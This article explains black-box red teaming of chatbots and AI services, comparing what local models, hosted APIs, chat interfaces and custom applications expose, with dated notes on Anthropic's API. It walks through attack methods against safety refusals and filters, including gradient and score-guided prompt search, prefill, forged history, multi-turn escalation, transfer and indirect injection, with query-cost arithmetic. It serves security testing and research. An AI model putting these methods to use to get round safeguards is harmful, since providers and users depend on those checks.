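# Black-Box Red Teaming of Chatbots and Generative AI Services: What Each Interface Lets a Tester Do

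## Black-box testing and the four kinds of target

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The name comes from US military exercises of the 1960s in which a "red" team played the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unwanted behaviour and risks of misuse. In black-box red teaming, the tester cannot look inside the system and can only send inputs to a chatbot or other AI service and draw conclusions from the outputs.

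People use the term "red teaming" loosely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six publicly reported exercises, most of them by private companies, and the research literature. They found no consensus on scope, structure or what counts as success. They quote a 2023 US executive order that described red teaming as often done "in collaboration with developers of AI". NIST's definition does not include that phrase. An outsider with a consumer account usually works without the developer's collaboration.

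### Black, grey and white boxes

The colours describe how much the tester knows about the system and can access. In a white-box test, the tester has full access to the system, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its internal activity as it runs, and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) also includes the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) in white-box access. In a black-box test, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture without having its weights.

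Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through the same interfaces as normal use. But Casper and colleagues emphasize that the space of possible inputs is far too large to search, so testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they miss any failure that their guesses don't trigger.

### What the model receives and what it returns

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. It receives a sequence of tokens and produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

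Picking is called sampling, and temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous it is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of picking it is

p(i) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores 2 and 1. It picks the first 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Some programming interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities along with the text. Because the choice is random, the same input can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, so a tester learns little from a single try.

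A chat is a sequence of messages, each with a role. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions from the provider or developer, usually hidden from the user. User messages and the model's replies (the "assistant" role) follow. The model keeps no record between turns, so at every turn the software resends the conversation history with the new message at the end. The model receives all of this as one run of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security problems to this lack of separation.

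A service may run safety filters, which are separate programs that check the model's input or output and can block, replace or withdraw an answer. A filter differs from a refusal that the provider has trained into the model, although the two can look identical on screen.

A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether each output counts as a failure. Judges miss some kinds of failure. Feffer and colleagues point out that the classifiers in automated red teaming learn from existing datasets, which contain only certain types of offensive reply. The attack success rate is the share of tests that the judge marks as successes, and it means little unless the reader knows what counts as a test. For example, if a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and exactly one attempt succeeds for each of 50 goals and none for the rest, the rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of goals.

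### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. The user is the attacker. Prompt injection is text that makes an application's model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's.

Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection occurs only when untrusted text is joined to a developer's trusted prompt. He compares this to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safeguards built into the model itself.

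The attacker in a prompt injection can be either a user or an outsider, depending on the form. In direct prompt injection, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker is the application's own user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in a web page, document or email that the application later feeds to the model, and the victim is often the user.

A clothing shop's support bot shows the difference. A customer who gets the bot to write something that the model's provider forbids has jailbroken it. A customer who talks it into promising a discount against the shop's instructions has carried out a direct injection, which presumably breaks none of the provider's rules. If a stranger hides instructions in a product review, and the bot reads the review while helping somebody else, that is an indirect injection.

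Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. An injected text can carry a jailbreak. A consumer chatbot also has a system prompt, so a user who gets a forbidden answer out of it may have overridden the prompt, the training or both, and often can't tell which. Two widely used catalogues classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to the vendor blog post *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* from Pillar Security: the 2025 list of top risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. So a finding labelled "prompt injection" may be either, and the reader has to check who typed what to tell which it is.

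A tester can attempt a jailbreak with only a model and a way to send it text. Indirect injection requires an application that takes in outside material, and the tester must control some of that material, a capability Vassilev and colleagues call resource control.

### The path of a message through a product

A deployed product takes several steps to turn a user's message into an answer. They typically run in the order below, but real products drop some steps, repeat others, or run a filter while the model is still generating text.

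1. The service checks the account: whether the user has logged in, has any messages left, or is under a ban.
2. An input filter scores the message and can stop it before any model receives it.
3. The software chooses a model. Sometimes the user picks from a menu and sometimes the product decides without saying so. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, name hidden routing of this kind as one reason why an AI system's behaviour is hard to reproduce.
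4. The software puts the system prompt at the top.
5. It adds the conversation history, anything the product has stored about the user from earlier chats ("memory"), and passages it has looked up in documents or on the web. The looking-up is called retrieval-augmented generation.
6. The model generates its output, token by token.
7. If that output is a request to use a tool, such as a web search or an order lookup, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This can go round many times.
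8. An output filter checks the answer and can hold it back or replace it. If the text is already on the screen, the product may withdraw it.
9. The interface displays the result, with formatting, links and images, and may leave out the intermediate steps.

A refusal can come from step 2, 6 or 8, and the system prompt in step 4 can also cause one. A central complaint of Casper and colleagues is that black-box testing does not let anyone study a filter separately from the rest of the system.

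### One question, four targets

Chatbot testers commonly work with four kinds of target. A local model runs on the tester's own hardware, and the tester holds its weights. A hosted API is a programming interface through which software sends requests to a model that the provider runs. A chat interface is the website or app where a person types to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A custom application is a third party's product built on top of a model, such as the shop's support bot. The table gives the usual position at each step.

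| Step | Local model | Hosted API | Chat interface | Custom application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | None | On the tester's API account | On the user's account | Vary; some bots need no login |
| Input filter | Only if the tester installs one | Hidden, if present | Hidden, if present | Hidden; the developer's, the provider's or both |
| Choice of model | Tester picks the exact files | Tester names a model | Menu, or the product decides | Developer's choice, often undisclosed |
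| System prompt | Tester writes it | Tester writes it | Provider's, usually hidden | Developer's, usually hidden |
| History, memory, retrieved text | Tester supplies it | Tester can supply it | Product assembles it; tester sees part | Developer's software assembles it; tester may control a source |
| Model | Everything visible, every setting open | Some settings; sometimes log-probabilities | Text only | Text only |
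| Tools | Only those the tester connects | Those the tester switches on | The product's own | The developer's, sometimes with real customer data |
| Output filter | Only if the tester installs one | Hidden, if present | Hidden; the effect may show | Hidden; the effect may show |
| Display | Raw text | Data for the tester's software | Formatted page | Formatted page or chat window |

Now take a harmless question: can I wash a wool jumper at 40 degrees?

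On a local model, the question goes directly to the model. The tester can ask it a thousand times, count how often the answer is no, and read off the exact probability that the reply begins with "No". Holding the weights also makes white-box methods possible, so a black-box test of a local model is one where the tester chooses not to look inside it. Any refusal comes from either the model or the tester's own prompt, which makes the result easy to interpret. However, the test provides no information about the filters a company would put around the same model.

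Through a hosted API, a program sends the question together with a system prompt that the tester wrote. The conversation history is also text in the request, so the tester can invent it, including replies the model never gave. The tester cannot see the provider's internal systems. A blocked question may come back as an error or as a polite refusal, and the provider can change the model behind a name. Much published red teaming has relied on this kind of access. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdsourced teams had only API access. Expert teams also most often had API access, though developers sometimes gave them versions without safety guardrails.

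In a chat interface, the tester types the question into a box, and the product may add information before the model answers. It may use a stored note that the user lives in Chicago, so that the answer warns that 40 degrees Celsius is 104 Fahrenheit, or it may search the web first. The same model can therefore behave differently in the chat product than through the API. The tester sees the answer and maybe a note that a search took place, but not the text that the model received. If the answer is different the next day, the cause could be sampling, a revised system prompt, another model or something in memory.

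The shop's bot might look up the care label of the jumper this customer bought and answer that 30 degrees is the limit, or it might reply that it can only help with orders. That second reply seems to come from the developer's system prompt, but a filter could produce the same sentence. The custom application also has an input that a bare model lacks. If the bot draws on product reviews and anyone can post one, a tester can reach the model by posting a review instead of using the chat window.

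### What the label "black-box" leaves open

All four of those tests can be called "black-box", but sources disagree on whether the term still applies when the API returns the model's token probabilities. Casper and colleagues count sampling probabilities as grey-box information. Vassilev and colleagues treat log-probabilities, along with control over temperature, as a richer form of ordinary black-box query access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, lists log-probability access as a separate category.

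"Grey-box" has no firmer definition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigating AI incidents, use it to mean access to the logs, the system prompt and the retrieval store but not the model's weights. The shop testing its own bot would have that access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are coarse shorthand and that real access is patchy, since an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt.

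Even with an agreed boundary, the label "black-box" would not specify how many inputs a tester can send. An automated search that makes small random changes to a prompt and keeps the ones that help is a black-box method, since it needs only inputs and outputs, but it may need thousands of tries. A tester with an API and some money can run them in an afternoon. Doing the same by hand in a chat window is impractical, and the product may cut the user off long before the search is finished. The query budget (the number of inputs a tester can send before cost, rate limits or a ban stops them) matters about as much as what the tester can see.

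A black-box result describes the system the tester queried, on the day they queried it, rather than "the model" in general. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* recommends black-box access partly because its results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee does not extend to a different product built on the same model. A silent update by the provider can also make the result out of date. Dehghantanha and Homayoun single out such updates as a problem for preserving evidence.

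Feffer and colleagues list questions for any red-teaming exercise, including what kind of access the participants had and whether their resources realistically matched the adversary's. Readers can't answer either question from the statement "We red-teamed the chatbot with black-box access." It could describe one person typing forty messages into a shop's website without logging in, or a script that sends fifty thousand requests to an API, sets its own system prompt and receives log-probabilities in every reply.

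## What the documentation says each interface exposes

A tester's first evidence about an interface usually comes from the provider's reference pages, migration guides and changelogs. This documentation is more reliable on points that outsiders can check. If a provider writes that its API rejects a setting, anyone with an account can send that setting and see whether it returns an error, but outsiders have no similar way to check what the provider leaves out about its filters.

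Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a convenient case because its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list dated API changes back to October 2024. The company sells Claude in several lines: Haiku for high-volume work, Sonnet and Opus above it, Fable for the most demanding tasks, and Mythos, which matches Fable but is available only to approved organizations.

In the table, "hosted API" means Claude's API as of November 9, 2026, except in the rows on log-probabilities and fine-tuning, where it means hosted APIs in general. A date in a cell refers to either a change or the documentation that records it. Undated cells follow from how each kind of target works. The last two rows describe obstacles for the tester.

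| Control | Local model | Hosted API | Chat interface | Custom application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Given | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Log-probabilities | Given | Partly given: depends on provider and model | Withheld | Usually withheld |
| Sampling settings | Given | Partly given: older models only, rejected from Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Withheld | Usually withheld |
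| System prompt | Given | Given, and on newer models also mid-conversation (May 2026) | Partly given: users can save standing instructions (October 2026) | Withheld |
| Prefill | Given | Partly given: older models only, rejected from Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Withheld | Withheld |
| Editable history | Given | Partly given: limits on edits around reasoning (September 2026) | Partly given: the user's own messages at most | Usually withheld |
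| Visible reasoning | Given | Partly given: summaries on request (April 2026) | Partly given: whatever the product displays | Usually withheld |
| Fixed model version | Given | Partly given: until the model retires (November 2026) | Partly given: a name in a menu at best | Usually withheld |
| Fine-tuning | Given | Partly given: depends on provider and model | Withheld | Withheld |
| File and image input | Given, if the model supports it | Given: up to 128 MB per request (October 2026) | Usually given | Partly given: depends on the product |
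| Rate limits | The tester's hardware | Three usage tiers (June 2026) | Set by the user's plan | Set by the developer |
| Identity checks | None once downloaded | Most models open to any customer; Mythos 5.2 for verified organizations only (November 2026) | An account, usually | Vary |

### Weights, scores and further training

Without weights and gradients, a tester can't calculate which change to an input will help, and has to try changes and watch what happens.

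With log-probabilities, a tester needs far fewer queries to see how likely an answer is. Suppose a model starts its answer to the question about the wool jumper with "Yes" 1% of the time. An API that returns log-probabilities can show this in a single reply, as a score of about −4.6 (the natural logarithm of 0.01) next to "Yes". A tester who sees only text needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of getting that answer even once, since 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95. The scores also show when a reworded prompt has made an answer more likely without yet changing the text, which is information an automated search needs. Some hosted APIs return log-probabilities, often only for the few most likely tokens. Support can differ between models from the same provider, so a tester who plans to rely on the scores should check the documentation for the exact model.

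Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and gets a modified model to query, without seeing its weights. A tester can use this to find out how easily a little extra training removes a refusal, which prompting can't show. The provider can reject training data.

### How Claude's callers lost prefill and temperature

Prefill is text that the caller writes as the start of the model's answer. Developers used it to force a format, for instance by supplying the opening bracket of a structured record. Testers used it to test whether a model that had apparently begun to comply would continue.

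An earlier Anthropic guide recommended prefill as a "powerful technique" for skipping preambles, enforcing formats and keeping a role-play character consistent. In January 2025, the company extended it to requests that use tools. Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not support it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, prefilled requests to models from the 4.6 generation and Mythos Preview onward return a 400 error, which means the request is invalid.

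Anthropic says it dropped prefill for newer models because they follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefill no longer require it. It lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among those uses, and says Claude has become much better at refusing appropriately. Closing a familiar jailbreak route would be an obvious side benefit, but that is an inference, since Anthropic doesn't mention security there. Older models such as Haiku 4.5 still accept prefill, and callers of the newer ones can still place invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

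Using a different cloud provider doesn't seem to restore prefill. *Bug*, a user's complaint on Google's developer forum, describes the same error from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on Google's Vertex AI, though a single bug report is weak evidence.

Anthropic withdrew the sampling settings more gradually. Besides temperature, callers could set top_p and top_k, which restrict the model's choice to its most likely tokens. Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, accepted temperature or top_p but not both. Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejects non-default values for any of the three, as do Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and, according to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 5. Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values.

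On older models, a tester could set the temperature near zero to get almost the same answer every time, which made a finding easier to reproduce, or set it high to draw out rarer answers. The newer models allow only the default temperature, so the tester has to repeat the request and count how often each answer appears.

When it announced these models, Anthropic gave no reason for locking their sampling settings. Watermarking may be the reason. Anthropic wrote in a later entry, from November 2026, that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry its watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the text as AI-generated, if the request changes those settings. A provider that wants all its output watermarked therefore has a motive to lock them, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection itself.

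A reseller can hide the restriction. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, accepts temperature, top_p and top_k for Opus 4.7 but silently ignores them, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error. A tester who requests temperature zero through OpenRouter gets a normal-looking reply at the default temperature and may publish the wrong setting.

The main remaining setting is effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort is "high" on Opus 5 but "medium" on Opus 5.5. A tester who runs a script that doesn't set effort on both models may therefore test the newer one at a lower level without noticing.

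### Hidden reasoning and restricted history

Recent models write out reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read that reasoning may learn why the model refused, or that it suspected a test. Anthropic has shown its API customers less of this reasoning over time. In February 2025, Sonnet 3.7 could display its thinking step by step. The Claude 4 models of May 2025 returned a summary by default, with the full reasoning in encrypted form. Starting with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both released in April 2026, the default reply contains no readable reasoning. Callers can request a summary, and Anthropic charges for the thinking whether or not they do. On Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the API never returns the raw reasoning.

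Asking the model to copy its reasoning into the answer isn't a reliable way to see it. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the service may decline the request as "reasoning extraction". Testers also can't turn thinking off on Opus 5.5, so they can't compare its behaviour with and without thinking.

Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the API as stateless. The caller resends the conversation history with every request, so all of it was originally editable. A tester can start at the twentieth turn of an invented conversation, or rerun a real one with a single line changed. Without an editable history, the tester has to start again from the first turn to try each variation.

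Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back on the next turn so that the model can use them. In September 2026 Anthropic began to restrict edits to the context that precedes these blocks. On the affected models, the API now checks each block against the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it.

Say a tester asks about washing a wool jumper and gets an answer with a thinking block. Before asking a follow-up about drying, the tester changes "wool" to "silk" in the first question. The check fails and, by default, the API returns an error. Anthropic's developer guide explains that the tester can instead have the API discard the affected reasoning and continue, or remove all the thinking blocks and send only the text. So testers can still make up earlier turns in a conversation, but they can't attach Claude's genuine reasoning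 to them.

Anthropic does give a reason for this change. Its *Preserved thinking* cites distillation, which here means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A user who changed the messages before a thinking block could get Claude to reveal reasoning that Anthropic had encrypted. Anthropic calls such edits a common technique in industrial-scale distillation. A red teamer who reruns conversations with altered histories makes the same kind of edit for a different purpose.

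Whether the check is enforced depends on the model and the age of the account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. Two testers could therefore send the same sequence of edited requests to Fable 5.1 at the same time and one would get an error while the other got an answer, so the age of the account belongs in the write-up.

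Message threads, which Anthropic released in beta on November 2, 2026, keep the conversation on Anthropic's servers, so each later request carries only the new messages. Anthropic says this makes requests smaller and replies faster. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, which is inconvenient for a tester who needs longer to plan the next prompt. Threads are opt-in, so a tester who wants to edit earlier messages can keep sending the full list.

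A caller can sometimes write the conversation history even when a server stores it. OpenAI's reference page for its Assistants interface shows a caller creating a thread on the server that already contains messages.

### Instructions, files and refusal labels

Anthropic has added some controls and removed others. API callers write the system prompt, which lets a tester imitate a deployed product or measure how much of a behaviour comes from the instructions. Since Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026, they can also insert system messages partway through a conversation, and Claude gives these the same authority as the system prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic raised the limit on images or PDF pages from 100 to 600 for requests that use the largest context window. File and image input lets a tester check whether safeguards that work on typed text also work on a scanned page.

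Refusal labels are probably the most useful addition for red teaming. When a safety classifier on Fable 5 declines a request, the API marks the reply as a refusal and can name a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A refusal from the model's own training normally arrives as ordinary text, so a tester can tell at least some of the filter's blocks from the model's refusals. This partly addresses Casper and colleagues' complaint that black-box access doesn't let anyone study a filter on its own.

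The fallback option can undo that advantage. A caller can ask Anthropic to rerun refused requests on another model, and a request that Opus 5 refuses on cybersecurity grounds can fall back to Opus 4.8. A tester who turns this on has to check which model produced each answer.

Users of the Claude app can save standing instructions, but they can't replace Anthropic's system prompt. Anthropic (2026) says in its app release notes that memory is on by default for individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) and off by default for Team and Enterprise organizations. Users can edit or delete what Claude remembers. If a tester doesn't check these memories, earlier conversations may affect the responses along with the current prompt.

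A text box in a browser can give a tester API access rather than a chat interface in this sense. Anthropic's "playground" for developers, for example, runs on a web page and supports every setting of the main API. A report on tests run there would mislead readers if it said only "tested in the browser".

### Versions, quotas and identity checks

A fixed model version lets others repeat a result. Anthropic gives Opus 5 a fixed ID, but an ID stops working once the model is retired. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2025, announced its retirement ten months later, and shut it off on August 5, 2026. Researchers can request continued access through a special programme, but nobody else can still check a finding about Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's API. Retirement dates can differ between clouds. Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 on its own API in February 2026, but the model remained available from Amazon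 and Google.

Default settings can also change while a model's ID stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic changed the default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, so April and June results collected without setting top_p came from slightly different samplers.

Rate limits determine how much a tester can do in a day. Anthropic raised its limits in June 2026 and merged its usage tiers into three. Customers can look up their own limits. A sudden jump in traffic can also trigger errors.

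The cost is often manageable. Fifty thousand requests to Opus 5.5, each with 500 tokens in and 500 out, would use 25 million input tokens at $4 per million and 25 million output tokens at $20 per million, for a total of $600. Anthropic's batch service halves that. Long reasoning would raise the cost, since thinking counts as output.

Refused requests also count against the rate limits. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped charging for requests that it refuses before producing any output. In September it resumed charging for these refusals in three categories, including biology and reasoning extraction, saying it measures few false positives in them. Red teamers trigger these refusals on purpose, so the change affects them more than it affects most customers.

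Identity checks can prevent a tester from using a model at all. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations that have passed one of Anthropic's verification programmes, such as the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, which is open to ordinary API customers. An unverified tester can study Fable 5.2 but can't confirm that Mythos 5.2 refuses the same requests.

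Since October 2026, the developer of a custom application has been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that a safety restriction can apply to that customer rather than to the whole business. Someone probing a shop's support bot may therefore be identifiable to the model's provider as well as to the shop.

### Open weights, on the tester's hardware and on someone else's

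None of these restrictions applies when testers run an open-weight model on their own machines, since the developer of such a model lets people download the weights. The tester writes all the text the model receives, so they can use prefill and invented history without permission. The sampling code runs locally and can return log-probabilities. The tester can also read any reasoning the model writes out. The developer can release a new version but can't remove the old one from the tester's machine.

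All of this applies to the local copy, but not necessarily to every service that offers a model under the same name. A hosting company that runs the same weights chooses which settings to accept and may add its own system prompt or safety filter. A refusal from a hosted copy could therefore come from the host's filter, even if the model itself would have answered. The host may also run a compressed copy to save memory, which can change the answers slightly. Open weights also don't prevent an intermediary from changing what a request does without returning an error, as OpenRouter's handling of temperature on Opus 4.7 shows can easily happen.

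### Undisclosed layers and unannounced changes

Providers document only the layers they choose to. Even for those layers, a category such as "cyber" identifies the policy area but not how the classifier scores a message or what threshold it uses.

Some layers belong to the provider's customers. Since August 2026, Enterprise customers have been able to connect Claude to their own security server, which allows or denies each governed prompt before the model receives it. The feature covers the ordinary chat product, so an employee who tests Claude through a work account may be testing the employer's filter, and Anthropic's public pages don't show what the employer blocks. For a custom application, such as a shop's support bot, the tester may have no documentation, because the business has little reason to publish how it works.

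Changelogs have gaps and mistakes of their own. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic's changelog recorded that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been restored, but it has no entry for the loss of access, which is explained in a separate linked statement. Two weeks later, an entry on mid-conversation system messages corrected earlier notes on which models supported them. Anthropic also reuses page addresses, and one that refers to Opus 4.7 now leads to the guide for Opus 5.5. A tester who relies on a documented setting should save a dated copy of the page.

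API changelogs can miss changes that matter to testers, because providers write them for developers whose software might break. A provider has to warn developers before removing prefill, since programs that rely on it will fail, but it may not announce that it has retrained a classifier or reworded the chat product's system prompt, which breaks no programs. Testers can check for such changes by sending the same set of harmless and borderline prompts at the start and end of a study, with enough repeats to tell a real shift from random variation. A clear shift would show that something had changed, but not in which layer.

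## Which methods need which access: threat models and query counts

An adversarial method works only if the target accepts the input the method sends and returns the feedback the method needs. A tester who knows what an interface accepts and returns can therefore rule out many methods before trying them. In security research, a threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

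### What a search gets back

Gradients give a search the most guidance. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack on language models, adds a string of tokens to a request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to start its answer with words the attacker has chosen, usually an agreement to help. In each round, it uses the gradient to find promising token swaps, tests some of them on the model, and keeps the best one. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so GCG itself runs only on a local model.

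In 2024, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues pointed out in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* that only shortlisting the candidates needs a gradient. Choosing the best one takes only a score for each, which an API can supply. In their version, a small open model on the attacker's own hardware draws up the shortlist and the target model scores it. Against one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, each round produced 8,192 candidates, of which 32 went to the API. A second version uses no local model and needs moderately more queries. It can work without the gradient because the gradient was a fairly weak signal.

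This attack depends on log-probabilities for text in the prompt, which OpenAI stopped returning around September 2023. Hayase and colleagues then reconstructed them from other API features at a higher cost. OpenAI changed one of those features in March 2024. As of May 2024, the log-probabilities were still recoverable, but only through a procedure that would have made the attack much more expensive again.

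Most interfaces return only text, but a human tester can still read a refusal, guess what triggered it and rephrase the prompt. Software can do the same with three models: an attacker that writes prompts, the target, and a judge that grades the answers. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev et al. (2025) call this automated model-based red teaming and note that it needs only query access to each model.

Sometimes the tester learns only whether the target refused, for instance because a filter replaces every blocked answer with the same sentence. Researchers have studied this situation most in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". A "decision-based" attack on a classifier uses only the final label. It can start from an input that gets the wrong label and move it step by step towards the input the tester wants misclassified, discarding any step that makes the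 label correct. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, however, reports that attacks on live cloud image services work less well than research papers had claimed, and attributes this to common mistakes in those papers. Neither finding gives a query count for chatbots, where a "small step" between two prompts is much harder to define.

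A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target during the search. The attacker finds a prompt that works on a local model, using gradients if they help, then sends it to the target. This gives someone with only a chat window some of the benefit of white-box methods. But the local model has to resemble the target. Hayase and colleagues also found that transfer could not make a model produce one exact string, which is harder than getting it to comply in some form.

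### Why a score is better than a yes or no

If a combination lock has four dials of ten digits each and shows only whether it has opened, a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If it also shows how many digits are correct, the thief can turn one dial at a time and open it within 40 tries. Words in a prompt are less independent than dials, since a word that helps in one sentence may hurt in another, but a score for each attempt still lets a tester keep small gains and build on them.

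Many of those gains are too small to see in text. Suppose a new wording raises the chance that a model starts its answer with "Yes" from one in a million to one in 100,000. A tester with log-probabilities could see the improvement, if the API reports them for tokens that unlikely, but a tester who sees only text will almost certainly get "No" both times.

A judge can recover part of this information by grading answers on a scale such as 1 to 10. A refusal that includes some general background gets a better grade than a flat refusal, which gives the attacker model a sign of progress. However, the judge grades only the text, so it would also miss the change from one in a million to one in 100,000.

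### What the tester has to be able to send

Control over the input can replace a lot of searching. GCG may take hundreds of rounds to make a model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A tester who can prefill the reply can write that agreement directly and see whether the model continues. A tester who can forge the conversation history can show the model earlier turns in which it seems to have complied. A tester who can set the system prompt can check whether the model stops refusing when the instruction to answer appears where the developer's instructions go.

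Other methods need only ordinary messages, but more of them. Repeated sampling sends the same prompt many times to get a rare answer. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that NIST describes, starts with harmless-looking prompts and adapts each one to the last reply until the model gives an answer it would not have given in one step. Indirect prompt injection, by contrast, needs control over outside content that the target reads.

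The table sets these methods against the four targets. "Yes" means that the interface permits the method, whether or not it would succeed.

| Method | What it needs | Local model | Hosted API | Chat interface | Custom application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score-guided search | Log-probabilities; many queries | Yes | Only if the API returns scores | No | Rarely |
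| Attacker model with a judge | Text; repeated queries | Yes | Yes | By hand, for a few rounds | Depends on the developer's limits |
| Search on refusals alone | Refused or not; many queries | Yes | Yes | By hand, for a few rounds | Depends on the developer's limits |
| Repeated sampling | Text; one prompt sent many times | Yes | Yes | Small samples | Small samples |
| Manual jailbreak | Text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
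| Long conversation | Text; many turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the product keeps the history |
| Changed system prompt | Text; control of the system prompt | Yes | Yes | No; standing instructions at most | No |
| Prefill | Text; control of the answer's first words | Yes | Some models | No | No |
| Forged history | Text; control of earlier turns | Yes | Yes, with limits on reasoning | No | Rarely |
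| Fine-tuning | Control of training examples | Yes | If the provider sells it | No | No |
| Transfer | A similar local model; one query to confirm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect injection | Control of content the target reads | If the tester builds the application | If the tester builds the application | If the product reads outside content | If the tester controls a source |

A tester who has only the chat interface is mostly limited to manual jailbreaks, long conversations, transfer attacks and sometimes indirect injection. These methods need few queries, so the tester can carry them out by hand.

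### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try of a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, and no try affects any other. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of tries needed to reach a chosen P:

*n* = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the model gives the forbidden answer once in a thousand tries (*p* = 0.001), a tester needs about 2,995 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Each tenfold drop in *p* raises the number of tries needed about tenfold, from 29 at 10% to 299 at 1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. The first success at *p* = 0.001 comes on try 1,000 on average, but a tester who stops there will have seen one only 63% of the time.

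At the Opus 5.5 prices and message lengths used earlier, 2,995 tries would cost about $36. They would take 50 hours in a chat window at one try a minute. A tester who gives up after 40 tries has a 4% chance of catching the failure. The failure may still matter to the provider, because if a million users send a similar message, about a thousand will get the forbidden answer.

The formula can also reconcile success rates that seem to conflict. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 tries, so two papers could correctly report 5% and 92% for the same attack on the same model.

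Now take a tester who has made *n* tries and seen no success. Some values of *p* would make that run of failures very unlikely, so the tester can rule them out. With 95% confidence, the upper limit on *p* is the value at which *n* straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A prompt that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3%, or one success in every 34 tries. After 40 failures the rate could be about 7%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. The limit applies only to the exact prompt and setup that the tester repeated, because a different wording has its own *p*.

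### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula requires the tries to be independent and *p* to stay the same. Many real tests don't meet both conditions, but a tester can come close by sending the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time, with the default sampling settings and no memory.

At temperature zero, a hundred nearly identical answers may provide little more information than one. In a single long conversation, the model's earlier refusals are part of the input for each new answer. Memory in a chat product can carry information from one attempt into the next conversation. A provider might also tighten its filters on an account after several blocked messages, which would lower *p* as the test goes on. Or it might update the model halfway through, so that the tester samples two systems.

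Pooling different prompts causes a subtler error. Suppose half of a tester's prompts work 2% of the time and the other half never work. The average is 1%, so the formula gives a 95% chance that any one prompt will work at least once in 300 tries. But 300 tries of each prompt will break nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the prompts overall. A tester who wants to estimate how many goals an attack can reach has to make repeated attempts at each goal separately.

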